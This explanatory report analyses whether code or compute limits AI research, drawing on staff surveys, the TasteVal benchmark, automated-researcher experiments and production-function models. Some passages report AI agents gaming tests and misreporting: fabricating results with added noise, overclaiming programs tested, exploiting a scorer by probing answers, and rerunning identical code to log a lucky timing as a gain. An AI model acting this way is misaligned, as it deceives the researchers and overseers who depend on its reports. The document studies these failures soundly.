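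The choice of measure affects both surveys and computer logs. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), which combined a survey with records of what developers typed, 82.3% of respondents said that AI tools had raised their productivity. The logs were consistent with this, in that AI users' typing grew faster than other developers'. But typing more is a poor sign of achieving more, and someone who hands all their coding to an agent may type less. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures across the research on coding assistants, while a typical study used about five. They conclude that the assistants can help productivity but that no simple answer holds in every setting.

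### What a fourfold gain means at Anthropic

Outside studies mostly cover ordinary software work. The best-known figure for frontier AI research comes from Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company was then using internally. Anthropic asked technical staff how much the model raised their productivity compared with having no AI at all. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4 times, a measure that a few enormous answers affect less than they would an ordinary average. METR describes the survey as a Slack poll of 130 people.

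Anthropic took the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported seriously, but did not think its research was going four times as fast. It explained that promising ideas need testing at large scale, which takes compute. It estimated that the gain sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two, and that doubling the pace this way would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

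Ten times the reported fourfold gain would be a gain of about 40 times. If the elasticity of progress with respect to productivity were constant, it would be about 0.19, since 40 to the power 0.19 is about 2. A fourfold gain would then make progress only about 1.3 times faster. Such a weak response would mean that something other than staff productivity, most likely compute, was the main limit on progress at Anthropic. The company did not publish the calculation behind its estimate, so outsiders can't check it.

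Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the 4 meant. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) sets out four quantities that people might have in mind when they talk about productivity:

| Quantity | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | How many times faster would everyone have to work, without AI, to be as useful? |
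| Parallel labour acceleration | How many times more staff would the company need, without AI? |
| Current work acceleration | How many times longer would last week's work have taken without AI? |
| AI's share of the work | How much of the work, such as lines of code, did AI do? |

Serial labour acceleration, also called labour uplift, covers everything people do, including meetings and thinking. A company gains much less from four times as many people than from people who work four times as fast. Current work acceleration can be higher still, because it includes tasks that nobody would have done by hand. METR's question about speed roughly measures current work acceleration, and its question about months comes closer to measuring labour uplift.

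Greenblatt's own rough guess was a labour uplift of about 1.55 for Anthropic as a whole and 1.75 for research engineering. Greenblatt thought that well-informed Anthropic employees who had considered the question in detail would put the uplift closer to 1.5 than to 4. If the true figure had been 4, Greenblatt would have expected AI to fully automate coding in 1.3 years instead of about four.

The dispute is also about how much a given labour uplift would speed up progress. Greenblatt thought a labour uplift of about 5 times would be enough to double the pace of AI progress, using a formula that gives labour a much larger role than Anthropic's estimate seems to. If Anthropic meant labour uplift, the two disagree sharply about how strongly compute limits research. If the figure of 4 was mostly a general impression of how helpful the model was, there may be little disagreement, because the figure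 should not be used in such a calculation.

Greenblatt's guess also rests on judgment, informed partly by conversations with Anthropic employees. But it at least refers to a defined quantity, so better evidence could prove it wrong. Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish the survey question and say how long people had spent answering it, and suggested giving more weight to employees who understood the different kinds of uplift than to a representative sample.

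In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. Anthropic investigated each one and found that it was real, but smaller than or different from what staff had first thought. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a person's idea rather than made a discovery of its own. Anthropic checked only positive claims, so it could not have found successes that staff had overlooked. Still, the findings are consistent with the model greatly speeding up execution while people continue to supply most of the ideas.

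### Staff opinion as safety evidence

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. Its main evidence was a survey asking 16 employees whether the model could do the job of an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic relied on staff opinions because its models had begun to pass most of its automated tests of research ability.

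METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey. The lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50%", so those who thought the chance was 45% gave the same answer as those who thought it was zero. The sample of sixteen people was small. The survey began with a statement that it would help the company decide whether the model had reached a level requiring stricter safeguards, and the key question appeared in a table of abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might lead people to understate the model's abilities.

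Five employees at first gave the model at least a 50% chance of meeting the threshold. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify their answers. Four lowered their estimates to below 50%, and the fifth never directly answered the question. METR had no evidence of strong pressure on them, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic nevertheless reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR called this a significant problem because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

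METR thought the survey could not support the conclusion that the risk was very low, but it still agreed with that conclusion. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated a risky field of research.

People in the productivity studies mostly seem to exaggerate how much AI helps them, whereas this survey's design could have made the model look weaker than it is. The direction of the error depends partly on what staff think the question is for, so a company can't apply one standard correction to everything they report.

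A question about replacing researchers also does not cover the case most relevant to the bottleneck, in which AI speeds up research without replacing the people who direct it. METR points out that AI could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, and that this could still speed up progress enormously. Every employee could then truthfully say that the model was no substitute for a researcher. How much faster the company moved would depend on how much the work AI took over had been holding it back.

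Anthropic again asked employees whether its model could replace an entry-level researcher, this time about Mythos Preview. Of the 18 surveyed, one thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance after three more months of work on its tools. Anthropic did not follow up on their answers this time, although it suspected that doing so would have lowered the estimates. Employees said the model's main weaknesses included research taste, checking its own work and managing vague, week-long tasks. Employees could still report large productivity gains despite these weaknesses if the gains come mostly from coding.

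### Questions that would separate coding from research

Self-reports are better evidence of where AI helps than of the total gain. People know which tasks they have handed to an agent, but they can estimate less reliably how their last month would have gone without one, and less reliably still how fast their whole company would have moved. Self-reports can also show change over time if the same people answer the same question repeatedly, which METR hopes to arrange.

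Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes the speedup from AI as concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment, a distinction that a useful survey needs to make. It also describes the speedup as falling short of a lasting doubling of overall progress. Anthropic publishes few of the measurements behind these claims, for competitive reasons.

A survey could test that claim by asking about each part of a project separately. It could ask researchers how much of their gain in value would remain if AI still wrote and debugged their code but no longer suggested experiments or interpreted results. If most of it would remain, the gain comes mainly from coding. A second question could ask how much would remain if AI helped with everything except coding. The two shares might not sum to 100%, because a good experiment is worth more when someone can build it quickly,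 but a large difference between them would still help show where the gain comes from.

Surveys are also more informative when they ask about well-defined and vague tasks separately, rather than only about replacing researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026) discusses a fuller survey that Anthropic later published about Mythos Preview. Staff thought the model would probably manage week-long tasks that were well defined, but gave it only about an even chance with vague ones. Most did not expect it to become a full substitute for an entry-level researcher.

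Neither approach deals with compute. A survey could do so by asking research managers how much extra experiment compute would make up for losing coding agents for three months. If a team would accept 10% more chips, the agents are not adding much to its progress, but if it would want five times as many, coding help is worth a great deal at the current supply of chips. Unlike general questions about productivity, this one compares the two inputs directly. METR already recommends asking managers or productivity specialists, since they are more used to weighing tools against other spending.

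Managers could also report facts instead of estimates, such as how many experiments are coded and waiting for chips, and how many of last month's results changed a decision. If the queue grows while coding gets faster, chips are probably the tighter limit, but if chips sit idle while people write code, coding is still the tighter limit.

The most convincing way to check how much AI speeds up work would be to take the tools away. METR asked its respondents what they would give up to keep AI for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. METR treats this as weak evidence because the answers varied enormously, the salaries were only Claude's estimates, and employers get most of the value of employees' AI tools. It suggests that a future survey actually remove some people's access for a month, with a known probability. An AI company could remove only coding agents from randomly chosen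 teams, then compare how many useful experiments each team completed. The company would have to enforce the restriction, since METR could not get all its developers to finish their tasks without AI even when it was paying them.

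## Experiments that test research judgment apart from coding

One experiment is to give everyone the same excellent coder and see how much their results still differ. If writing code is what limits research, it should matter little who directs that coder. Taking coding agents away from a team would instead show how much the team depends on them.

### The same coder for everyone

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the research judgment of 20 AI models and 24 human experts separately from their coding ability. It split the work between two roles. The Researcher, the model or person under test, describes experiments in words and interprets the results. The Coder, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the measurements. The Researcher never sees the code, and the Coder is not told whether its instructions come from a person or a model.

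Several rules stop the Coder from contributing its own judgment. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder must mark the experiment as failed and list what was missing. Its reports must not explain the results or suggest what to try next. A separate monitoring model rejects descriptions that are too vague to carry out or that dictate how to write the code.

The eight tasks cover work such as choosing training data, training small language models, and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that no model can learn the answers in training, but they published a similar, unused task. In that task, the Researcher gets about five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages and picks 500 million to train a small model. The score is how well the model predicts good-quality text, with every language weighted equally.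 The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so the Researcher has to decide how many times to repeat the Zulu text, how strictly to filter the rest, and which of these questions to test first.

Each run gets 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, and can do only one experiment at a time. The experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. They spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before they began, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Each model's score was averaged over six runs per task, so the comparison somewhat favours the humans.

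### Judgment measured in chip hours

Jaffe and Sherburn score judgment by how much computing power it saves. Their compute multiplier is:

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needs to reach score S / chip hours the model needs to reach score S

Here S is the lower of the two runs' final scores. If the expert finishes with S after 40 hours and the model reaches S after 20 hours on the same hardware, the multiplier is 2, and the model counts as having twice the expert's judgment.

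That is different from getting the result in the same time on half the hardware. A researcher who runs experiments one after another can learn from each before choosing the next, whereas extra chips only let them run more experiments in each round.

The table shows some of the results. In the last column, a score of 0 matches a deliberately crude solution and a score of 1 matches the best expert's solution, regardless of the compute the model used.

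| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
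| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |

The multiplier rose about 85-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5, even though the Coder stayed the same. Once code is easy to produce, judgment therefore greatly affects how much compute a result takes. The individual figures are uncertain because a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, so Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more. The multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. They also use this trend in forecasts of AI progress.

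Final results have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period. Opus 5.5 reaches the experts' level 2.3 times as fast but ends only 14% ahead of them. Gains usually get smaller late in a run, so a slightly better result can take many more chip hours to reach. The multiplier therefore doesn't mean that Opus 5.5's research is 2.3 times as good. Saving compute is still very valuable for a company short of chips.

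Newman argued in 2025 that AI would learn to code experiments long before it learned to choose them well. On these narrow tasks, the best model has already outperformed the experts. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, including the expert's pay.

### What happens without a clear score

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether a model works better when it can write and inspect its own code. They let Opus 4.8 do both jobs, and it made roughly three times as many training runs within the same chip budget. The extra runs did not raise its multiplier, which was 0.80, almost the same as the 0.84 it got when it worked through the Coder.

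More thinking seemed to help Opus 5.0, whose multiplier rose from 0.58 at its lowest reasoning effort to 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the maximum. The intervals overlap, but the pattern fits what Forethought's interviewees expected from AI copies that could think carefully before using scarce chips.

The models' weaknesses were also in judgment. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, and neither did the human solutions. These tasks therefore mostly reward combining and adjusting known methods.

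All the tasks come with a fast, reliable score, which real research often lacks. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the practice scores from the models. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, both drops could be due to chance. The experts had also been able to see the score as they worked, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with experts who couldn't. Both models built their own tests instead. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it guessed the hidden test contained, while Opus 4.5 mostly tested on training data it had set aside, and those results often predicted the real score poorly.

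*TasteVal* doesn't test the ability to choose a problem, an important part of research judgment, because the Researcher is given one. The Researcher also never has to predict whether a method that works on one chip will work on thousands.

### Faster chips and no better papers

Another way to find the bottleneck is to add compute and see whether the results improve. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents choose their own research questions on 13 computer science topics, run the experiments and write complete papers. The 117 papers cost about $9 each, and none was good enough for a leading conference.

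The agents normally used one Nvidia A6000, a much slower chip than an H100. Zhang and colleagues then reran one agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, on H100s, three times for each of the eight topics that needed a graphics chip. (The paper lists one H100 in its set-up and eight in its results.) The average review score was 4.26 with the H100s and 4.51 with the A6000, on a scale where 6 is borderline. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck was the agent's ability to design experiments, not compute.

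The result shows no sign that better chips helped, but it doesn't show that they hurt. Scores rose on three topics, fell on four and stayed the same on one. The reviewers were the three AI agents themselves, and the harshest gave scores 2.8 points lower on average than the most generous, so a difference of 0.25 means little. The runs on both kinds of chip had matching budgets. If those budgets were set in money rather than hours, the runs on faster chips also had less time.

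The explanation about experiment design is plausible, though. Zhang and colleagues judged 41% of Codex's original papers too thin to support their conclusions, for example because they used one small dataset or a single run of an experiment whose results vary by chance. Codex planned fewer than six experiments per paper, so it had little use for a faster chip.

Two other failures had more to do with honesty, and extra compute would not fix them. Kimi Code, an agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had typed the desired results into one program and added random variation around them. Claude Code claimed in one paper to have tested 87 programs when its files supported only 20.

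*TasteVal* helps explain why GPT-5.4 gained nothing. A Researcher with better judgment can do more with extra compute, and GPT-5.4's compute multiplier in *TasteVal* was 0.21, meaning that an expert needed only about a fifth of the compute to match it. Weaker models also tended to stop improving partway through a run. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved after the first 30 chip hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's.

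Compute could be the bottleneck at Anthropic or OpenAI even though it wasn't for Codex. The people directing the work at a frontier company already have good judgment and long lists of ideas they don't have the chips to test. Many of those ideas need testing at a scale that even eight H100s can't provide, whereas the agents knew what hardware they had and could choose questions to fit it. A company also wants a better model, which is a different goal from a higher review score.

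### Nine agents and one number

In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents had a large budget for trying ideas and a clear measure of success. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. It stands in for a future AI safety problem in which people may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

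The measure was the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

gap recovered = (trained student − weak teacher) / (best possible student − weak teacher)

A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small open models, so each training run took less than two hours. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best of these recovered 23% of the gap on a test of which chatbot answers people prefer. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and recovered 97% of the gap, in 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

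The comparison favored the agents. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, the agents had about seven times as many hours. The agents were also free to invent new methods, while the researchers were adjusting known ones. And the agents could submit unlimited solutions for scoring, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test.

The methods' results on other data and models are therefore more informative than the 97%. On new data, the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it gained half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full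 report identifies it as one that had recovered only 78% of the gap. Wen and colleagues suspect that they adapted it badly to the larger model, so the agents' ideas might still work at scale.

### Can many attempts replace judgment?

Based on the experiment, Anthropic suggested that if agents can run many experiments very cheaply, having many ideas might make up for poor taste. Wen and colleagues similarly ask whether research needs taste at all or only a diverse set of ideas.

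A simple calculation shows when this could work. Suppose that one in five of an expert's ideas succeeds but only one in fifty of an agent's. If each idea succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N ideas succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

The expert has a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts, while the agent needs about 55 attempts for the same chance. A company can easily run 55 attempts if each takes two hours on one chip, but it can't if each takes a tenth of its experiment compute for a month.

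The attempts also have to differ from one another. In the April experiment, humans gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as looking inside the model or giving some training examples more weight. Without these, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human researchers had. Agents also did worse when the direction was too detailed and they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps or choose from a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, because many of those ideas sounded sensible but failed.

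Scoring is the other difficulty. Suppose a small test passes every good idea and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas from the agent, the 20 good ones pass along with 49 bad ones, so only 29% of the ideas that pass are good. With 1,000 ideas from the expert, the figure is 83%. A faulty test is most harmful when a researcher relies on quantity, because someone then has to run bigger and more expensive experiments to find the good ideas among those that passed.

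Agents can also exploit the test. In the April experiment, some tried many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and built on it. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out which answers were correct. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of the tricks the agents used. Anthropic says it caught and disqualified the hacked entries.

Anthropic describes a purer example in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. An employee asked the model to make some code run faster. After finishing the real improvements, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, hoping for a lucky measurement. The code usually took about 7.58 microseconds, and the model recorded a run of 7.473 as a new best, although this 1.4% improvement was only chance variation.

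### Better tests and a second experiment

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a follow-up, used much stricter tests. It had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The agents had to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks at once without making it less capable, and a further benchmark was hidden from them. A monitoring model also read each method's code before it ran.

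With these precautions, the top-scoring method for each of the ten problems also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. How far quantity could replace judgment therefore depended a good deal on how people had designed the test.

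Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The best agent method beat the best human one on all seven problems the researchers tackled, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. But the researchers could not see their results and try again, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct contest.

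Another of their tests isolates human judgment better. They started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so on these problems an expert's starting idea added nothing the agents could not find by experimenting and reading the literature. The breadth of ideas was also unrelated to progress, unlike in April, and quick feedback may have mattered more. For flattery, 98% of the methods used the same published technique, which the agents kept refining.

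Anthropic then repeated the approach on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its safety training. In 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, while the finished Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. This was far better than the production-scale result in April. However, fine-tuning needs few chips, so making 50 attempts is practical for a company.

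### Who supplied the judgment

In all these experiments, people chose the problem and decided how to measure success. Their contribution is easy to overlook once an agent has produced an impressive result. Anthropic found that some supposed discoveries by Mythos Preview were a person's idea carried out well. In other cases, it became less clear who deserved the credit after the company reconstructed the full sequence of events.

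An outside test of Mythos Preview gives a better idea of what the model could discover by itself. The testers gave it a machine-learning problem with an unpublished solution that depended on five key insights. It found four, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. They thought Mythos Preview missed the fifth partly because it was short of time and partly because it judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. Solutions to this problem were also unusually easy to check.

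Much safety research has no such check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that safety research involves many vague tasks that are hard to supervise. They warn that automated research could therefore produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that a dangerous model is safe, even if the agents don't intend to deceive anyone. More attempts would not help if nobody could tell which had succeeded.

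Research on making models more capable often has a much clearer measure of success, such as how well a model predicts unseen text. Agents can use that measure to test a great many ideas on small models. But many of the best-scoring ideas will have succeeded by chance or because of something peculiar to small models, and a company can afford only a few large runs to check them. Good judgment matters most when choosing ideas for those runs, and experiments so far have hardly tested how well agents make that choice.

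## Economic models of how code, labour and compute combine

Anthropic's staff each merge about eight times as much code as they did before 2025, but the company estimates that AI has sped up its overall progress by well under a factor of two. Relating these figures requires estimating how much labour uplift the extra code represents and how much that uplift speeds up research. Economists have formulas for both, but nobody has measured most of their inputs, so the formulas are mainly useful for showing which assumptions a conclusion depends on.

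### From code to labour uplift

Kwa worked through the first step in July 2026, treating a researcher's output as a mixture of code and everything else, such as planning, reading and writing up results. The simplest formula for such a mixture is known as Cobb-Douglas:

research output = code^b × other work^(1 − b)

Here b is the share of working time that researchers spent on code before AI. If b is 0.5 and AI doesn't help with the other work, eight times the code gives a labour uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.83. Amdahl's law would give only 1.78 for an eightfold coding speedup, because it keeps the list of tasks fixed. In Kwa's model, researchers still spend half their time on code and produce much more of it.

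The uplift depends heavily on b. It is about 1.9 when b is 0.3 and about 4.3 when b is 0.7. Kwa uses 0.5 throughout for simplicity and says a more thorough analysis should vary b.

The uplift depends much less on how easily code can replace other work. Kwa tried elasticities of substitution between the two from 0.5 to 2, and the uplift stayed between 2.75 and 2.91. It stays high even at a low elasticity, when extra code normally does little good, because Kwa starts from the amount of code people produced, not from how fast they can write it. If code were a poor replacement for other work, researchers would have moved most of their coding time to other work. With an elasticity of 0.5, they would now spend only 17% of their time coding, and could have produced eight times as much code only if coding had become 23 times faster. That speedup would have given them much more time for everything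 else. With an elasticity of 2, they would spend 83% of their time coding, and coding would need to be only 4.8 times faster.

The agreement is partly luck, because the uplift is least sensitive to the elasticity when code has grown by a factor of e² (about 7.4), which is close to eight. Kwa also thinks coding at Anthropic is less than 23 times faster and still takes more than 17% of people's time, which would put the elasticity above 0.5.

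### If much of the new code is worth little

In the calculation so far, every new line of code counts as much as an old one. Kwa relaxes this by splitting code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts and assuming that AI speeds up the low-stakes part far more. For example, if half of coding time used to go on low-stakes code, that code would now be about 23 times faster to write and high-stakes code only 2.8 times faster. If the share was anywhere between 30% and 90%, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

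AI may also take more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines with it. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by a middle value of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase and an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa doubts that longer code matters much more than this. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began, so a switch from human code to longer AI code can't explain most of it.

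Unneeded code is a more serious problem. Suppose three quarters of the new code is worth only a tenth as much per line as ordinary code. Eight units of code are then worth 2 + 0.6 = 2.6 units of ordinary code, and the uplift is about 1.6. If all the code is also 1.83 times as wordy, the uplift is only about 1.2.

Kwa argues that people's choices set a minimum value for such code. Someone who can build a minor tool 25 times faster than by hand, and does so instead of core work, presumably thinks the tool is worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as core code that would have taken as long to write by hand. This minimum is too low to rule out the example above, and it holds only if people divide their time sensibly.

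Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree. Greenblatt's guess in April was 1.55 for Anthropic as a whole. Public evidence can't rule out either estimate. In Kwa's simplest model, an uplift of 1.55 would mean that eight times as much code was worth only 2.4 times as much. AI also helps with work other than coding, which is a reason for a higher estimate. If it made that work just 1.3 times faster, the model's uplift from eight times as much code, counted at full value, would rise from 2.83 to 3.2.

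### From labour uplift to faster research

The second step adds experiment compute. In an appendix to the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt uses a Cobb-Douglas formula again:

research progress = labour^a × compute^(1 − a)

Greenblatt's best guess for a, the exponent on labour, is 0.55. In this model, doubling both labour and compute doubles progress. If compute stays fixed, doubling progress takes 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, times as much labour. Greenblatt considers values of a from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible and says the choice makes a big difference.

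The table combines this formula with Kwa's assumption that half of labour was coding. Every result is a multiple of the previous pace of research.

| Value of a | Labour needed to double progress | Progress with 2.83 times the labour | Progress with twice the code | Progress with twice the experiment compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10.1 | 1.37 | 1.11 | 1.62 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 1.77 | 1.21 | 1.37 |
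| 0.7 | 2.7 | 2.07 | 1.27 | 1.23 |

Under Greenblatt's best guess, doubling compute speeds up research more than doubling code does, so code isn't the bottleneck. Code has a larger effect than compute only if a, the weight on labour, is above two thirds. Even then, code has only the same effect as researchers' other work, which makes up the other half of labour.

That comparison is between equal percentage increases, which aren't equally easy to achieve. Doubling a frontier company's chips costs billions of dollars, whereas coding agents multiplied code by eight within about a year and a half. At a = 0.55, eight times the code gives 1.77 times the progress, which is more than doubling compute does. So coding agents can be the largest recent source of faster progress at a company even though code was never its tightest limit.

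Company spending suggests a lower value of a. If a company divides its research budget sensibly and markets are competitive, the share it spends on compute should equal compute's exponent in the formula. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts that share at 59% to 75% for frontier companies, with a central value of 67%. That leaves about a third for labour, so doubling progress would take eight times as much labour, and Kwa's 2.83 would speed research up only 1.4 times. These assumptions are strong, because companies buy chips under long contracts and can't hire good researchers as quickly as they would like. Still, spending shares provide one of the few checks on a that don't rely on anyone's impressions.

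Greenblatt's formula covers research, which is only part of AI progress. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to better algorithms and a third to larger training runs. By that split, research that goes 1.77 times as fast makes overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. Greenblatt used the same method to estimate that doubling overall progress requires a labour uplift of about 5.

The total speedup could still be large, because compute is growing too. Kwa notes that it is tripling every year, which alone multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year in Greenblatt's formula. If compute grew eightfold in two years while labour uplift reached 3.5, research would go 5.1 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. AI would account for only a factor of two. Research could therefore become several times faster without crossing a safety threshold that counts only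 the AI-driven part.

### When extra labour stops helping

In a Cobb-Douglas formula, the tenth doubling of labour helps as much as the first. That can't be right for every kind of research. If experiments are essential, a company with enough researchers to fill every chip gains little from more of them. A more general formula allows for this by including σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute:

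progress = [w × labour^ρ + (1 − w) × compute^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight w sets how much labour matters at the start. Economists call this production function the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form. When σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 1, it becomes the Cobb-Douglas form.

Take equal weights, fixed compute and ten times the labour. Cobb-Douglas gives 10^0.5, or about 3.2 times the progress. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the result is:

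1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/1) ≈ 1.8

Adding labour can only shrink the first term towards zero, so progress can never exceed 1/0.5 = 2 times its old pace. At the start, 1% more labour gave 0.5% more progress. After the tenfold increase, it gives only 0.09% more, because compute is now by far the tighter limit.

| Elasticity (σ) | 3 times the labour | 10 times | 100 times | 900 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
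| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.7 | 3.2 | 10 | 30 | None |
| 2 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 30 | 240 | None |

For the labour uplifts that people estimate today, the elasticity σ makes little difference. Tripling labour multiplies progress by between 1.5 and 1.9 in every row. Estimates of what coding agents have done so far therefore depend much more on the weights than on σ. The value of σ becomes important once AI can do most research tasks and labour grows a hundredfold or more.

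Forethought asked five interviewees to imagine the same increase in thinking as in the 900-fold column. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times normal progress, which with equal weights corresponds to elasticities from about 0.37 to just under 1. The interviewees, who know the work well, therefore mostly expected labour and compute to be complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is plenty of the other, but they disagreed about how strong this effect is.

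### Estimates from what companies buy

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from company records. They looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. If companies can easily substitute one for the other, they should move heavily towards whichever gets cheaper. The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

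Their estimate of σ depended heavily on how they counted compute. It was 2.58 when they counted raw calculations and −0.10 when they counted experiments close to the size of a frontier model. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements such as left and right shoes.

Both answers come from the same spending data. Calculations have become far cheaper, and companies have spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. Buyers spend this way when a cheaper input can replace a more expensive one, so labour and compute look like substitutes. But frontier models grew faster than calculations got cheaper, so experiments near the frontier became more expensive. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on those experiments, as buyers do with something they can't replace, which makes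 labour and compute look like complements.

So the elasticity depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If researchers can learn what they need from runs of a fixed size, a large supply of AI labour could advance research a long way on today's chips. If each test must be, say, a hundredth the size of the current frontier model, compute soon limits how much can be tested, even with unlimited labour. Better algorithms don't relieve this limit in Whitfill and Wu's model, because they make the frontier run more effective as well as the experiments.

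Better research judgment could ease the compute constraint. Whitfill and Wu's model includes a factor for how far researchers can extrapolate from small runs, but they hold it constant. A researcher, human or AI, who could predict frontier results from runs a thousandth of the size instead of a hundredth would get ten times as many useful experiments from the same chips. Writing the code faster wouldn't have that effect.

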